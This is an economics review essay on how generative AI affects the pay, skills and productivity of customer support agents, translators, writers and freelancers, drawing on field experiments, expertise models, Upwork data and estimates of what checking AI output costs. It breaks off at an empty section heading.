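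A European financial company used AI to analyze all of each agent's calls, and trainers used the results in their regular one-on-one coaching. The AI generated no text, and the agents never used it themselves. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) compared two teams that received this coaching early with colleagues who had not, and found that the coached teams' calls became about 10 percent shorter. Only five teams took part, so something peculiar to one team could have affected the result. Still, the finding suggests that some of what beginners gain from a suggested reply is feedback that managers had no time to give.

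The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a much larger trial on its shopping platform Taobao in early 2024, described in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents with access identified problems 7.9 percent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter overall. Ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within three days with the same problem, normally 38 percent, didn't change.

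| Study | Agents | Measure | Average | Newest or weakest agents | Longest-serving or best agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 | Issues resolved per hour | +15% | +36% | No clear change |
| Zhang and Narayandas | 138 | Time to reply to a message | −22% | −70% | Smaller gains than for new agents |
| Fouarge and colleagues | About 150 | Time per call | −10% | −17% | −7% |
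| Ni and colleagues | 5,940 | Time per chat | −1.1% | −5.7% | No clear change |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the measures differ. The 8.5 percent fall in time per chat at the American software company is the figure to compare with Alibaba's 1.1 percent. The difference is still very large, and Alibaba's trial is the better experiment because it assigned the tool at random.

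Part of the difference is that Alibaba's agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using one in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1 percent. The work was also different. Chats lasted less than eight minutes, and identifying the problem took only 36 seconds, so even instant diagnosis would have saved less than 8 percent of the time. Waiting for customers to reply took up more than half of the chat. Agents also had to follow company rules about refunds and exchanges, and the assistant didn't allow them to offer more. They already had a searchable library of standard replies, and a chatbot had already dealt with the easier customers.

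The 15 percent figure therefore looks like a good estimate for long, difficult technical conversations but not for support work in general. Alibaba's model was much newer than GPT-3, so in these two cases the type of work seems to have mattered more than the age of the model.

The studies agree more about who gains. Beginners or weak agents gained most in all four, although the size of the effect at Alibaba is doubtful. Ni and colleagues ranked agents by their customer ratings before the trial, but customers rated only about 15 percent of chats, so some agents in the bottom fifth had probably just been unlucky. The estimated gain for that group is 0.81 points. Raw ratings rose by 0.80 among those who got the assistant, which would mean that similar agents without it hardly improved. That seems unlikely, because unlucky agents' ratings would tend to recover anyway, so the true gain is probably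 smaller.

The best agents at Alibaba did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers had to contact support again. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool encouraged these agents to switch between chats more often, which left customers waiting. The evidence for that explanation is fairly weak, but quality also fell among the top agents at the American company, where the tool, products and customers were different.

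AI doesn't always help the weakest workers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment in which 40 sales agents dealt with 3,144 customers, with or without help from a chatbot. The less skilled agents reported stress and lower morale, while the more skilled ones felt freer and more motivated. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI at a meal delivery company improved the mood of agents who worked only in chat but worsened it for those who also worked in other channels. They think the help in chat changed the standard these agents used to judge the rest of their work.

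This evidence doesn't cover writers or translators, though weaker writers also gained most in a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang. Support work is unusually well suited to such a tool because the company owns every conversation and knows which ones ended well, so it can train a model on examples of good work. Translators have large stores of past work too, but they have used translation memories for years, so they are more like Alibaba's agents with their library of replies than the agents at the software company. Writers rarely have a record of which texts succeeded.

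### Who keeps the gain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, the company's total demand for labor or the skills of the people it hired, so their study can't show whether agents, the company or its customers kept the gain. The software also cost enough that the company limited how many agents could use it, and the 15 percent gain doesn't account for that cost.

Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of an agent's take-home pay, and they thought the assistant might have raised those bonuses. They also warned that companies commonly raise the targets when too many agents reach them. An agent who went from 2 issues an hour to 2.3 would earn more until the company made 2.3 the new target, and would then handle 15 percent more issues an hour for the same pay as before.

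In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, augmentation raises the wage bill in proportion to output, but output grows only if customers want more of it. Quicker help may not much increase the number of people who need help with their payroll software. The European agents' calls got shorter, but the agents took no more calls a day on average, since clients decide when to call. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could have handled the same number of issues with 12 percent fewer hours of work. They add that better service might lead more customers to ask for help, so that the company would need more agents.

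With 60 percent of agents leaving each year, a call center could cut its hours by 12 percent in less than three months just by not replacing those who left. The people who lost out would be those it would otherwise have hired, and a study of existing agents would not include them.

Brynjolfsson's own later work makes this a serious worry. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analyzed payroll records for several million American workers up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and had grown by about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Companies had hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and the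 declines were concentrated where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with the tasks. They reported a similar pattern for customer service in a January 2026 presentation.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen don't claim that AI caused the gap, which halves when they allow for how many workers in each occupation have a college degree. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Still, their finding seems to conflict with the idea that AI especially helps beginners. They suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books and complements knowledge gained from experience, but the assistant at the software company seemed to supply the knowledge that comes from experience. Both findings could be right if a tool that makes beginners better also means that a company needs fewer of them, but neither study can test that.

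### Staying in charge

The augmentation view also depends on workers continuing to make the decisions. Alibaba's agents had full control over their replies, but when they used a suggestion, they sent it unedited in about four chats out of five. In those chats, they mostly just approved what the AI had written.

An employer can take that control away. Alibaba gave its assistant to all agents on February 20, 2024, and by May it had developed a system that answered some customers by itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the new system with 647 workers that August. Those in the treatment group supervised the system while it handled routine requests, which made up less than 10 percent of chats, and took over when it had trouble. Customers gave these chats much lower ratings, but Alibaba extended the system to all workers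 the day after the trial ended. It still paid them for every chat, including those the AI completed, so at first the workers shared in the gain. That arrangement may not last once the system needs little supervision.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that companies may move from assisting workers to replacing them. They also point out that the best agents wrote many of the conversations that trained the assistant but gained least from it. They suggest paying agents for their contributions to the model, because ordinary bonuses reward chats per hour or problems solved, not the value of a conversation as training data. The most skilled agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions as the months passed, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work. If these agents stop working out their own answers, the next version of the assistant will have fewer good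 examples to learn from.

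## The case that AI saves a great deal and still devalues the workers' skill

The software company's best agents helped train an assistant that did little for them, and some economists expect this to happen often. These economists accept that AI may save a great deal of money, which would mean it isn't so-so automation, but they think it can still leave the workers whose skill it copies worse off.

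AI can save a great deal and still devalue workers' skill because the so-so test concerns the demand for labor in the whole economy, while the loss falls on one occupation. Suppose machines take over 0.1 percent of all tasks, all of them translation, at a twentieth of what translators cost. The cost ratio of 20 is far above the threshold of 5.3, so this is brilliant automation. The national wage bill rises by about 0.13 percent even in the short run, and an average worker on $50,000 gets about $65 more a year. But a displaced translator who goes from a $60,000 job to a next-best job at $45,000 loses $15,000 a year.

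In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that automation can lower prices and raise other people's wages while seriously harming workers whose expertise it makes obsolete. They define expertise as the know-how a task requires, which pays well only if the task is valuable and few people can do it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of classes and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A technology that makes rare know-how common can therefore cut people's pay even though their work is as useful as before.

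### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor and Neil Thompson, also at MIT, built a model around this idea in *Expertise* (2025). They rank tasks by difficulty and assume that a worker can do every task up to her own level and none above it. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. Each worker must do all the tasks that machines don't, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter the occupation. Every occupation also includes some tasks that anyone can do but no machine can.

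An occupation might have tasks at difficulty levels 0, 3, 5 and 8. If a machine takes over levels 3 and 5, workers have more time for level 8. They produce more, nobody new can compete with them, and their pay rises. If the machine takes over level 8 instead, anyone who can manage level 5 can do the job, so more people enter and pay falls. Pay and employment therefore move in opposite directions, at least relative to the rest of the economy.

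In the version of their model that Autor and Thompson solve mathematically, machines start with the easier expert tasks and work upward. Workers in the same occupation can therefore benefit while machines do their simpler tasks, then lose their advantage when machines reach the hardest one. Total output always rises in this model, but some workers always end up worse off.

Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Software did much of the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the difficult problems. Between 1980 and 2018 their average pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, and their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For inventory clerks, software took over the record-keeping and price calculations and left mostly counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number grew from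 538,000 to 1.48 million.

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared government descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 for 303 American occupations. They used a language model to match tasks with the same meaning but different wording, so they could identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They scored each task's expertise by how unusual the words in its description were, reasoning that a description meant for job seekers uses a word like "conduit" only when plainer words won't do. The measure works poorly for executives, whose tasks are described in vague phrases like "prepare plans". It may also underrate writers, since describing good prose takes no jargon.

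When an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations differ), its wages rose by about 18 percent. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 percent less employment. Separately, an occupation whose set of tasks grew by 10 percent had about 3 percent higher wages and 14 percent more employment. Actual changes in expertise were usually much smaller than a standard deviation. Among the broad groups, clerical work changed most, by about 0.03 standard deviations a decade, which would account for a wage rise of only about half a percent. But some individual occupations moved a long way in opposite directions, as the two kinds of clerk did.

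The evidence on wages is stronger than the evidence on employment. Autor and Thompson estimated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Wages fell where those tasks had been the expert ones and rose where they had been the simple ones. But the matching result for employment appears only when they exclude four occupations that nearly collapsed, including telephone operators. Their model assumes that some tasks always stay with people and that customers buy much more when a service gets cheaper. Neither was true of telephone operators, who may be a better precedent for support agents than inventory clerks are.

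### A translator and a support agent

Translation memories took over the repetitive part of translators' work, which should have made the remaining work more expert. A language model instead takes over the skill that took them longest to learn, writing fluent sentences that mean the same as the original. They become post-editors, who check the draft, talk to the client and send the invoice.

The effect on her pay depends on how hard checking is. If it takes as much knowledge of both languages as translating does, no new people qualify, and Autor and Thompson's model gives no reason for her pay to fall. But if the client will accept someone who can polish the English but can't read the Japanese, she has far more competitors. A hotel might accept that for its website, but a law firm couldn't for a contract. Post-editing could therefore pay badly for some kinds of text and well for others.

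Pay can also fall when checking is difficult, if clients think it's easy. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients treat correction as work almost anyone can do and pay less for it than for a new translation. Yet a fluent mistake is hard to spot, and correcting a draft can take more care than starting from scratch. Rajpal cites research in which people paid less for work done with AI even when its quality was the same. This mechanism differs from the one in *Expertise* because the post-editor loses money without facing any new competitors. It should weaken if clients learn from costly mistakes, but many clients order translations because they can't read one of the languages.

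A support agent's hardest task is usually finding out what is wrong and how to fix it. When an AI assistant suggests the diagnosis and the wording, the agent is left to judge whether the suggestion fits and to deal with the customer's mood. Beginners at the software company caught up with experienced colleagues much faster with this help, so the company had less reason to pay extra for experience.

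Support agents have less to lose than translators, though, because their training is short. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that automating a task people can learn in a few hours destroys little expertise. The loss would fall mainly on the best agents, whose advantage comes from years of handling difficult conversations.

Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, interpret the software company's results more hopefully, as showing a faster route to mastery. But they suspect the pairing of agent and assistant may not last. In chess, a person and a computer together could for a short period beat either one alone, but then the programs became so good that the person added nothing.

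They also show how one tool can help some members of an occupation and hurt others. Writing basic code is a chore for a senior programmer but the most valuable thing a junior one can do. The same is probably true in an advertising agency, where a junior copywriter mainly contributes first drafts, while the creative director is paid to choose the idea and persuade the client. Autor and Thompson think that apprenticeships and other training could replace the lost entry-level work if experienced people remain valuable enough.

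Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, replace the single scale of expertise with a model in which each worker is better at some tasks than others. They estimated these skills from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey, then simulated what would happen if language models automated information processing. In the simulation, office workers who are best at handling records leave their jobs and earn less. Those who are best at coordination or dealing with customers stay and earn more, and the biggest gains go to people who enter these jobs because records work no longer keeps them out. By this reasoning, a translator who writes beautifully but dislikes clients has more to fear from AI than one who writes mediocre prose but has clients' trust. Freund and Mann did not observe these effects in the job market.

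### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types by their effects on expertise and the labor share, and illustrate four of them with electrical work.

| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same |
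| Automation | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| New task-creating | Fiber optics, which electricians must learn to install | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-leveling | A device that reads blood oxygen through the skin | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |

Only technologies that create new tasks are "unambiguously pro-worker" in this scheme, because they make new know-how valuable without competing with anyone's existing know-how. Expertise-leveling technologies let less expert workers do tasks that once required an expert. For example, measuring blood oxygen used to take one person to draw the blood, another to analyze it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. A medical technician can now do it alone in seconds. Doctors don't suffer much if they can turn to more complicated cases, but experts who have no harder work available face more competition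 for the work they already do.

The software company's assistant seems to belong in this last category, so the best evidence for the augmentation view also supports the argument that experts lose. Most technologies combine several types, and a language model can level expertise in one company and automate tasks in another.

Taxi driving shows what leveling can do to an occupation. Apps like Uber removed the need to know a city's streets or own an official taxi license. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. The newcomers gained work and now far outnumber the earlier drivers. Translators could see the same fall in pay without the growth in jobs, unless clients order much more translation when it gets cheaper.

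Acemoglu and colleagues use Hollywood screenwriters to show that workers distinguish between kinds of automation. Screenwriters welcomed word processors, which spared them retyping and left the storytelling to them. They resisted AI, which was one of the issues in their long 2023 strike. Both technologies save labor, but studios pay screenwriters for their skill at telling stories, and only AI threatens to reduce the value of that skill. The strike is imperfect evidence, since the writers were also fighting over streaming payments and the size of writing teams.

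### Skill and price on Upwork

If AI makes workers more alike, clients should care less about who does a job and more about what it costs. Economists call this commoditization. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026) argue in *The Commoditization of Labor* that simplifying jobs raises productivity but makes workers easier to replace, which weakens their bargaining position and can lower their pay.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for this effect on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. In March 2026 they collected every profile they could find by searching the site, then kept the 49,610 workers who had listed a job category and won at least one contract in 2022. These workers had 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

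Siddiq and Zhang divided the information about each worker into four parts: her description of herself, her education and past jobs, her reputation on the site, and her hourly rate. They used a language model to turn the text into numbers, then estimated how well the four parts together predicted the number of contracts each worker won in each quarter. They measured each part's contribution by running the prediction with every possible combination of the four and averaging the difference that adding the part made. They then used difference-in-differences to compare job categories with high and low AI exposure before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Translation had the highest exposure score, and photography had one of the lowest.

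After the release, skills and reputation contributed about 7.8 percent less to predicted hiring in the most exposed categories, compared with unexposed categories, while price contributed about 1.1 percent more. Over the last four quarters, the figures were 10.1 and 1.8 percent, so the change was still growing more than three years after the release.

The 7.8 percent fall does not by itself show that clients valued skill less. The four contributions add up to predicted hiring, and contracts fell by about 7 percent in the most exposed categories, so the contributions had to fall by roughly that much in total whatever clients thought about skill. A profile also shows that its owner is a translator, so part of the fall may mean that clients wanted less translation. The rise in price's contribution is more informative because it went against the general decline.

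Two further comparisons are more persuasive. Siddiq and Zhang split workers into halves according to how strongly their skills and reputation had predicted hiring before ChatGPT. Relative to the weaker half's contracts, the stronger half's fell 6.2 percent more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones, and 10.3 percent more in the last four quarters. When they split workers by hourly rate instead, the more expensive half lost 3.2 percent relative to the cheaper half, which could be chance, but 7.9 percent in the last four quarters, which probably isn't. If clients had come to see a high price as a sign of quality, they would have shifted toward the more expensive workers.

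Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only as it stood in March 2026, so they had to assume that descriptions, job categories and hourly rates had changed little since 2021. They could reconstruct only reputation for each quarter. The data omit workers who had closed their accounts, and if AI drove many of them away, the real losses were larger than measured. About 61 percent of the contracts were for a fixed price, so the posted hourly rate is a rough guide to what clients paid. The sample also leaves out anyone who joined after 2022, so it can't show whether less skilled people have entered these occupations, which is the other half of what Autor and Thompson would predict.

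Commoditization is also especially likely on Upwork, because clients there buy short, clearly defined jobs from strangers. A publisher that has worked with the same translator for ten years has other reasons to keep her.

### Losing the skill itself

"Deskilling" can mean that a job comes to require less skill or that a worker loses skill she no longer practices. Anthropic's researchers studied the first kind using two million records of people using its language model Claude in November 2025, according to heise online's *AI Use*. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that people tend to use Claude for tasks that require more education than the average task. If those tasks disappeared from people's jobs, the remaining work would require less skill in many occupations, including technical writing. But this assumes that a task leaves the job once someone does it with AI. Claude succeeded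 at only 66 percent of complex tasks, so people presumably still do much of that work themselves.

Rajpal is more concerned with the second kind. He argues that freelancers learn mostly through paid work, so a writer who spends her days correcting machine drafts no longer gets the practice through which she learned to write. Employees can learn from colleagues or on courses their employers pay for, but freelancers usually can't. His is a position paper and doesn't measure anyone's skills. It relies on earlier research, the cases of translation and software, and interviews with freelancers from an unfinished study, for which he gives no sample size.

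A related study, *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), has a clearer method but addresses a different question. The researchers surveyed 71 freelancers, 16 of whom mainly wrote or created content, and interviewed 20 of the 71. The freelancers used AI to plan their learning and try out unfamiliar skills, but they didn't trust it as their main way to learn because they had to check its answers. They focused on skills that would win them the next contract rather than on long-term development, and they had trouble proving their new skills to clients. The study didn't test the freelancers' abilities over time, so it can't show whether anyone's skills got worse.

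Rajpal expects that as models make fewer mistakes, clients will need less post-editing, and translators who have spent years doing it will have lost their old skill without learning a new one. Autor and Thompson describe a more hopeful sequence at Amazon, where software first took most of the thinking out of warehouse work and robots may now leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs. Something similar could happen in translation if models became reliable enough to translate routine text unchecked. A few translators would then earn good money from contracts and novels, where mistakes are expensive, provided they had kept translating in the meantime.

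## How much AI saves on writing and translation

A company saves nearly the whole cost of a translator if it can publish a model's translation unchecked, but much less if someone has to read every line. The three views of generative AI differ first on the size of this saving. Acemoglu's inputs imply a cost ratio of about 1.4, while economists who expect AI to devalue skill can accept a ratio of 20 or more. The short-run threshold for raising the wage bill is a ratio of about 5.3.

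### A writing experiment with 453 professionals

Noy and Zhang reported the best-known experiment on writing in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In January and February 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for good work. Three experienced people from the writer's occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing whether the writer had used AI.

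After the first task, a random half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to open an account.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40 percent) less, and its grades were 0.45 standard deviations (18 percent) higher. Weaker writers gained most. Those with low grades on the first task improved by one to two points and saved about ten minutes, while those with high grades kept their grades and saved about as much time. First-task grades also predicted second-task grades less well among writers with ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 among those without it.

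Not counting the small charge for the software, a 40 percent saving in time means a cost ratio of about 1.7. The ratio was probably higher for people who used ChatGPT, because a fifth of the ChatGPT group didn't use it and 10 to 20 percent of the control group did. If the whole saving came from the 60 to 70 percent of participants whose behavior the experiment changed, each of them saved 16 to 18 minutes, and their ratio was between 2.4 and 3.1, still well below 5.3.

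Most participants barely changed what ChatGPT wrote. A third said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Just over half said they had edited it, but on average they were active for only 3.3 minutes after pasting in the text, and people who worked on it for longer didn't get better grades. Noy and Zhang also had the graders score some raw ChatGPT output, which did as well as the texts people had submitted with its help.

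An employee might welcome finishing in 16 minutes what used to take 27, but her employer might conclude that she no longer adds anything the graders could see. Suppose the manager who would have ordered the press release prompts ChatGPT herself and reads the result, and this takes her three minutes longer than briefing a writer. The writer's 27 minutes would then have cost 9 times as much as the manager's extra time if the two earn the same, and 4.5 times if the manager earns twice as much. Noy and Zhang don't choose between the two interpretations.

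Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks suited ChatGPT well. A short prompt could describe everything the writer needed to know, and the graders rewarded clear, persuasive, fairly generic prose. The graders didn't check facts, because the researchers couldn't afford to pay them to check every claim. Eleven minutes of extra fact-checking would have cancelled the time saving. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT said it was no use in their job, mostly because it didn't know their customers or products. Two months after the experiment, 42 percent of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, against 27 percent of the control group. Noy and Zhang expect the gains in real work to be somewhat smaller than in their experiment, and people to matter more.

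### Drafting alone and the whole task

The 1.7 covers everything a writer does from opening the assignment to handing in the text. In the March 2023 draft of Noy and Zhang's study, participants without AI spent about 25 percent of that time thinking of ideas, 50 percent writing a rough draft and 25 percent editing. Half of 27 minutes is 13.5 minutes, which costs about $8 at an employed writer's median pay. A model writes a draft of the same length for a few cents, so the cost ratio for drafting alone is over a hundred.

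Very little of this advantage carries over to the whole task. With ChatGPT, the share of time people spent drafting fell by more than half, but the share spent editing more than doubled. Even if drafting had taken no time and the other steps had stayed the same, the ratio for the whole task would have been only 2. To pass 5.3, a tool would also have to remove most of the thinking and editing, cutting a 27-minute task to about 5 minutes.

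Economists who agree on the facts will therefore see brilliant automation if they define the task as drafting, and so-so automation if they define it as producing the finished press release. The better definition depends on what the company does next. If it keeps the writer for ideas and editing, AI has automated the drafting, and the cost of using it includes her pay for the extra editing. If it lets her go, AI has automated the whole job, and the cost includes her former colleagues' pay for any time they now spend on that work.

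### Translators and stronger models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated a short text without help and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Three experienced translators graded the results. Translators using a model took an average of 414 seconds per text instead of 601, or 31 percent less. Their grades were slightly higher, at 4.71 out of 7 instead of 4.51, but the difference could be due to chance. The cost ratio is about 1.5, lower than for writing.

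Even that figure may be too high for today's market, because the control group used no software, not even the translation memories that most professionals have.

Merali mainly tested whether bigger models help translators more. With each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, translators finished 12.3 percent faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Their earnings per minute rose by 16.1 percent, but only because the pay for each text was fixed in advance, and clients can lower it. Translators who had been slow on the first text saved 21.1 percent of their time with each tenfold increase, while fast ones saved only 4.9 percent.

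In a sequel with the same main title, Merali (2025) tested 13 models with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks included revising business reports. Tasks took 26 minutes on average. With access to any model, participants earned 81 percent more per minute before bonuses, and their grades rose by about a third of a standard deviation. The gain was much larger for analysis and writing than for tasks that required several programs, but participants had only a plain chat window, so this is weak evidence about current AI agents. Each year of progress in the models cut task time by another 8 percent.

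At that rate, the ratio would take about 13 years to reach 5.3. Merali, one of the more optimistic forecasters, projects that it will be a little above 4 after ten years. He uses Acemoglu's formula to estimate that AI will raise American productivity by 20 percent in a decade, but he doesn't exclude tasks where AI isn't cost-effective. He also enters a 175 percent rise in output per hour where the formula needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 percent. A 175 percent rise in output per hour means 64 percent less time per task, and entering 64 percent in the formula gives a productivity gain of about 7 percent.

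Merali's most important result is that people working with the best models produced worse work than those models did alone. On the analytical and writing tasks, experts graded unassisted people at 3.5 out of 7 on average and the best models alone at above 6. People working with those models averaged only about 4.3, even though a grade of 5 doubled their pay. People working with weak models averaged the same, so people improved poor drafts but made excellent ones worse. But as in Noy and Zhang's experiment, the tasks came with complete instructions, the conditions in which a model working alone is likely to do best.

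If this holds in ordinary offices, the 8 percent a year is a poor guide to what companies will save. A company could gain far more by having the model work without people than by giving people better tools, provided it can tell when the model's text is good enough.

### Blind comparisons with professionals

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the best test of AI on literary writing, the hardest case for a machine. Writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Then 28 readers with the same training as the writers, and 516 college-educated readers without it, chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

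When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers preferred the human writing by odds of roughly eight to one. The general readers leaned toward the AI, but they agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete books. After fine-tuning, the trained readers judged the AI's passage better written 58 percent of the time, and the general readers did so 70 percent of the time.

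For a typical author, the training and 100,000 words of output cost $81, about 0.3 percent of what the writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length. The writers' price must therefore have been around $27,000, and the ratio of their price to the AI cost is over 300. But the $81 buys raw text, and Chakrabarty and colleagues don't count the work of turning it into a coherent book. A publisher could spend up to about $5,000 on that work and keep the ratio above 5.3. Editing 100,000 loosely connected words into a novel for that amount seems hard, though perhaps not for the cheaper kinds of genre fiction.

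*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes the same reversal after fine-tuning, and also reports interviews in which writers learned that they had preferred the AI's text. Many responded that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. Some readers of novels will pay for that process and intention, but buyers of product descriptions almost certainly won't.

Professional translations no longer reliably score higher than those by AI models, even models without special training. In WMT, an annual evaluation run by researchers in the field, translators produce a reference version of each text and experts mark the errors in every version, including the human one. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reviewed these results in *REBEAL*. The human version had the best score in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it ranked second for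 Japanese to Chinese, eighth for English to Spanish, and sixth and ninth for English to German, which had two human versions.

The comparison somewhat favors the machines, since it sets one or two human translations against the best of 15 or more systems. It also uses ordinary commissioned translations, which are not the best that people can do but are what clients mostly buy. In 2024, experts found at least one error in 19 to 42 percent of the segments that people had translated, depending on the language pair, so a careful client has always had to pay for checking. The cost ratio should therefore include only the checking that machine translation needs beyond what human translation needs.

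### What checking costs

Tests on longer assignments give the fullest accounts of checking AI's work. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts with an average of 14 years of experience supplied real assignments from 44 occupations, including editing, journalism and customer service. Other professionals compared AI's work with the expert's without knowing which was which. The 220 assignments OpenAI made public took the expert an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at the occupation's median wage.

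GPT-5 did the same assignments for under a dollar each, which makes it 474 times cheaper. But graders preferred its work in only 39 percent of cases, and someone has to find out which cases those are. An expert took 109 minutes to judge a piece of work, at a cost of $86. If the expert reviews GPT-5's attempt and does the assignment herself whenever it falls short, the average cost is:

$1 + $86 + 61% × $361 ≈ $307

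The ratio is 361 divided by 307, or 1.18. It rises to 1.63 if the model can try again several times before the expert steps in.

A model that is far cheaper than an expert can still raise the total cost of the work. GPT-4o was 5,172 times cheaper than the expert, but graders preferred its work so rarely that using it cost more than not using it. The ratio of the cost without it to the cost with it was 0.90. GPT-5 cost much more to run than GPT-4o, but it was the only one of the four models OpenAI priced that reached a ratio of 1.18.

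Better models can't push this ratio very high as long as the review costs the same. Even if GPT-5's successor never failed, the company would still pay $86 for each review, and the ratio would be 4.2. With a perfect model, the ratio would pass 5.3 only if the review became about a fifth cheaper. Patwardhan and colleagues note that they don't count the time people spend reviewing one another's work, which would make AI look better if included, or the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would make it look worse.

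*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent results for editors and journalists. The researchers ran the same 220 assignments on models that they could host themselves, which excluded the leading commercial ones. The strongest, GLM 5.2, cost about $2 per assignment and did at least as well as the expert on 80 percent of the editors' assignments and 60 percent of the journalists'. At that cost and those success rates, OpenAI's formula gives ratios of about 2.3 for editors and 1.6 for journalists. However, there were only five assignments per occupation, and another AI model judged the results. It agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

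Zeinali and colleagues also report that experts who used AI as an assistant needed about 23 percent less time across all the occupations, including prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, so unassisted experts took about 1.3 times as long. This is a smaller saving than Noy and Zhang found with a much older model, probably because the assignments took hours and depended on source files, so there was more to read and check. GLM 5.2 matched the assisted experts only about half as often as it matched unassisted ones. A client who can hire a freelancer with a good AI tool therefore has less to gain from replacing the freelancer with AI than a comparison with unassisted experts suggests.

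Terribile measured post-editing speed using a translation company's records, which covered 90 million words by 879 translators in 11 language pairs over two and a half years. Post-editing was usually faster than translating from scratch, but speeds varied widely. These were real jobs rather than an experiment, so the company may have sent easier texts to post-editing.

Enrico Antonio Mion, a translator who also trains post-editors, told Slator (2023) that he corrects about 700 words an hour when the result has to be as good as a human translation and 1,000 when a lighter edit will do. That is 5,600 or 8,000 words in an eight-hour day. A common rule of thumb for translating from scratch is 2,000 to 3,000 words a day. Compared with 2,500, he is 2.2 times as fast with full post-editing and 3.2 times as fast with light. To be 5.3 times as fast, he would have to correct over 13,000 words a day,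 or about 1,650 an hour, and it is doubtful that anyone can compare two languages carefully at that speed. Clients may save more than this because they pay less per word for post-editing, but then part of their saving comes from cutting the translator's income, not from faster work.

*QE4PE* (2025) tested whether highlighting likely errors in machine translations helps professional post-editors work faster. The highlights made translators into Italian faster and hardly affected translators into Dutch. On biomedical texts, two thirds of those who had highlights worked more slowly with them than without, some at half the speed. The language and the subject affected speed more than the highlights did, so a company can't count on such a tool to reduce the cost of checking.

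### What companies stopped paying freelancers

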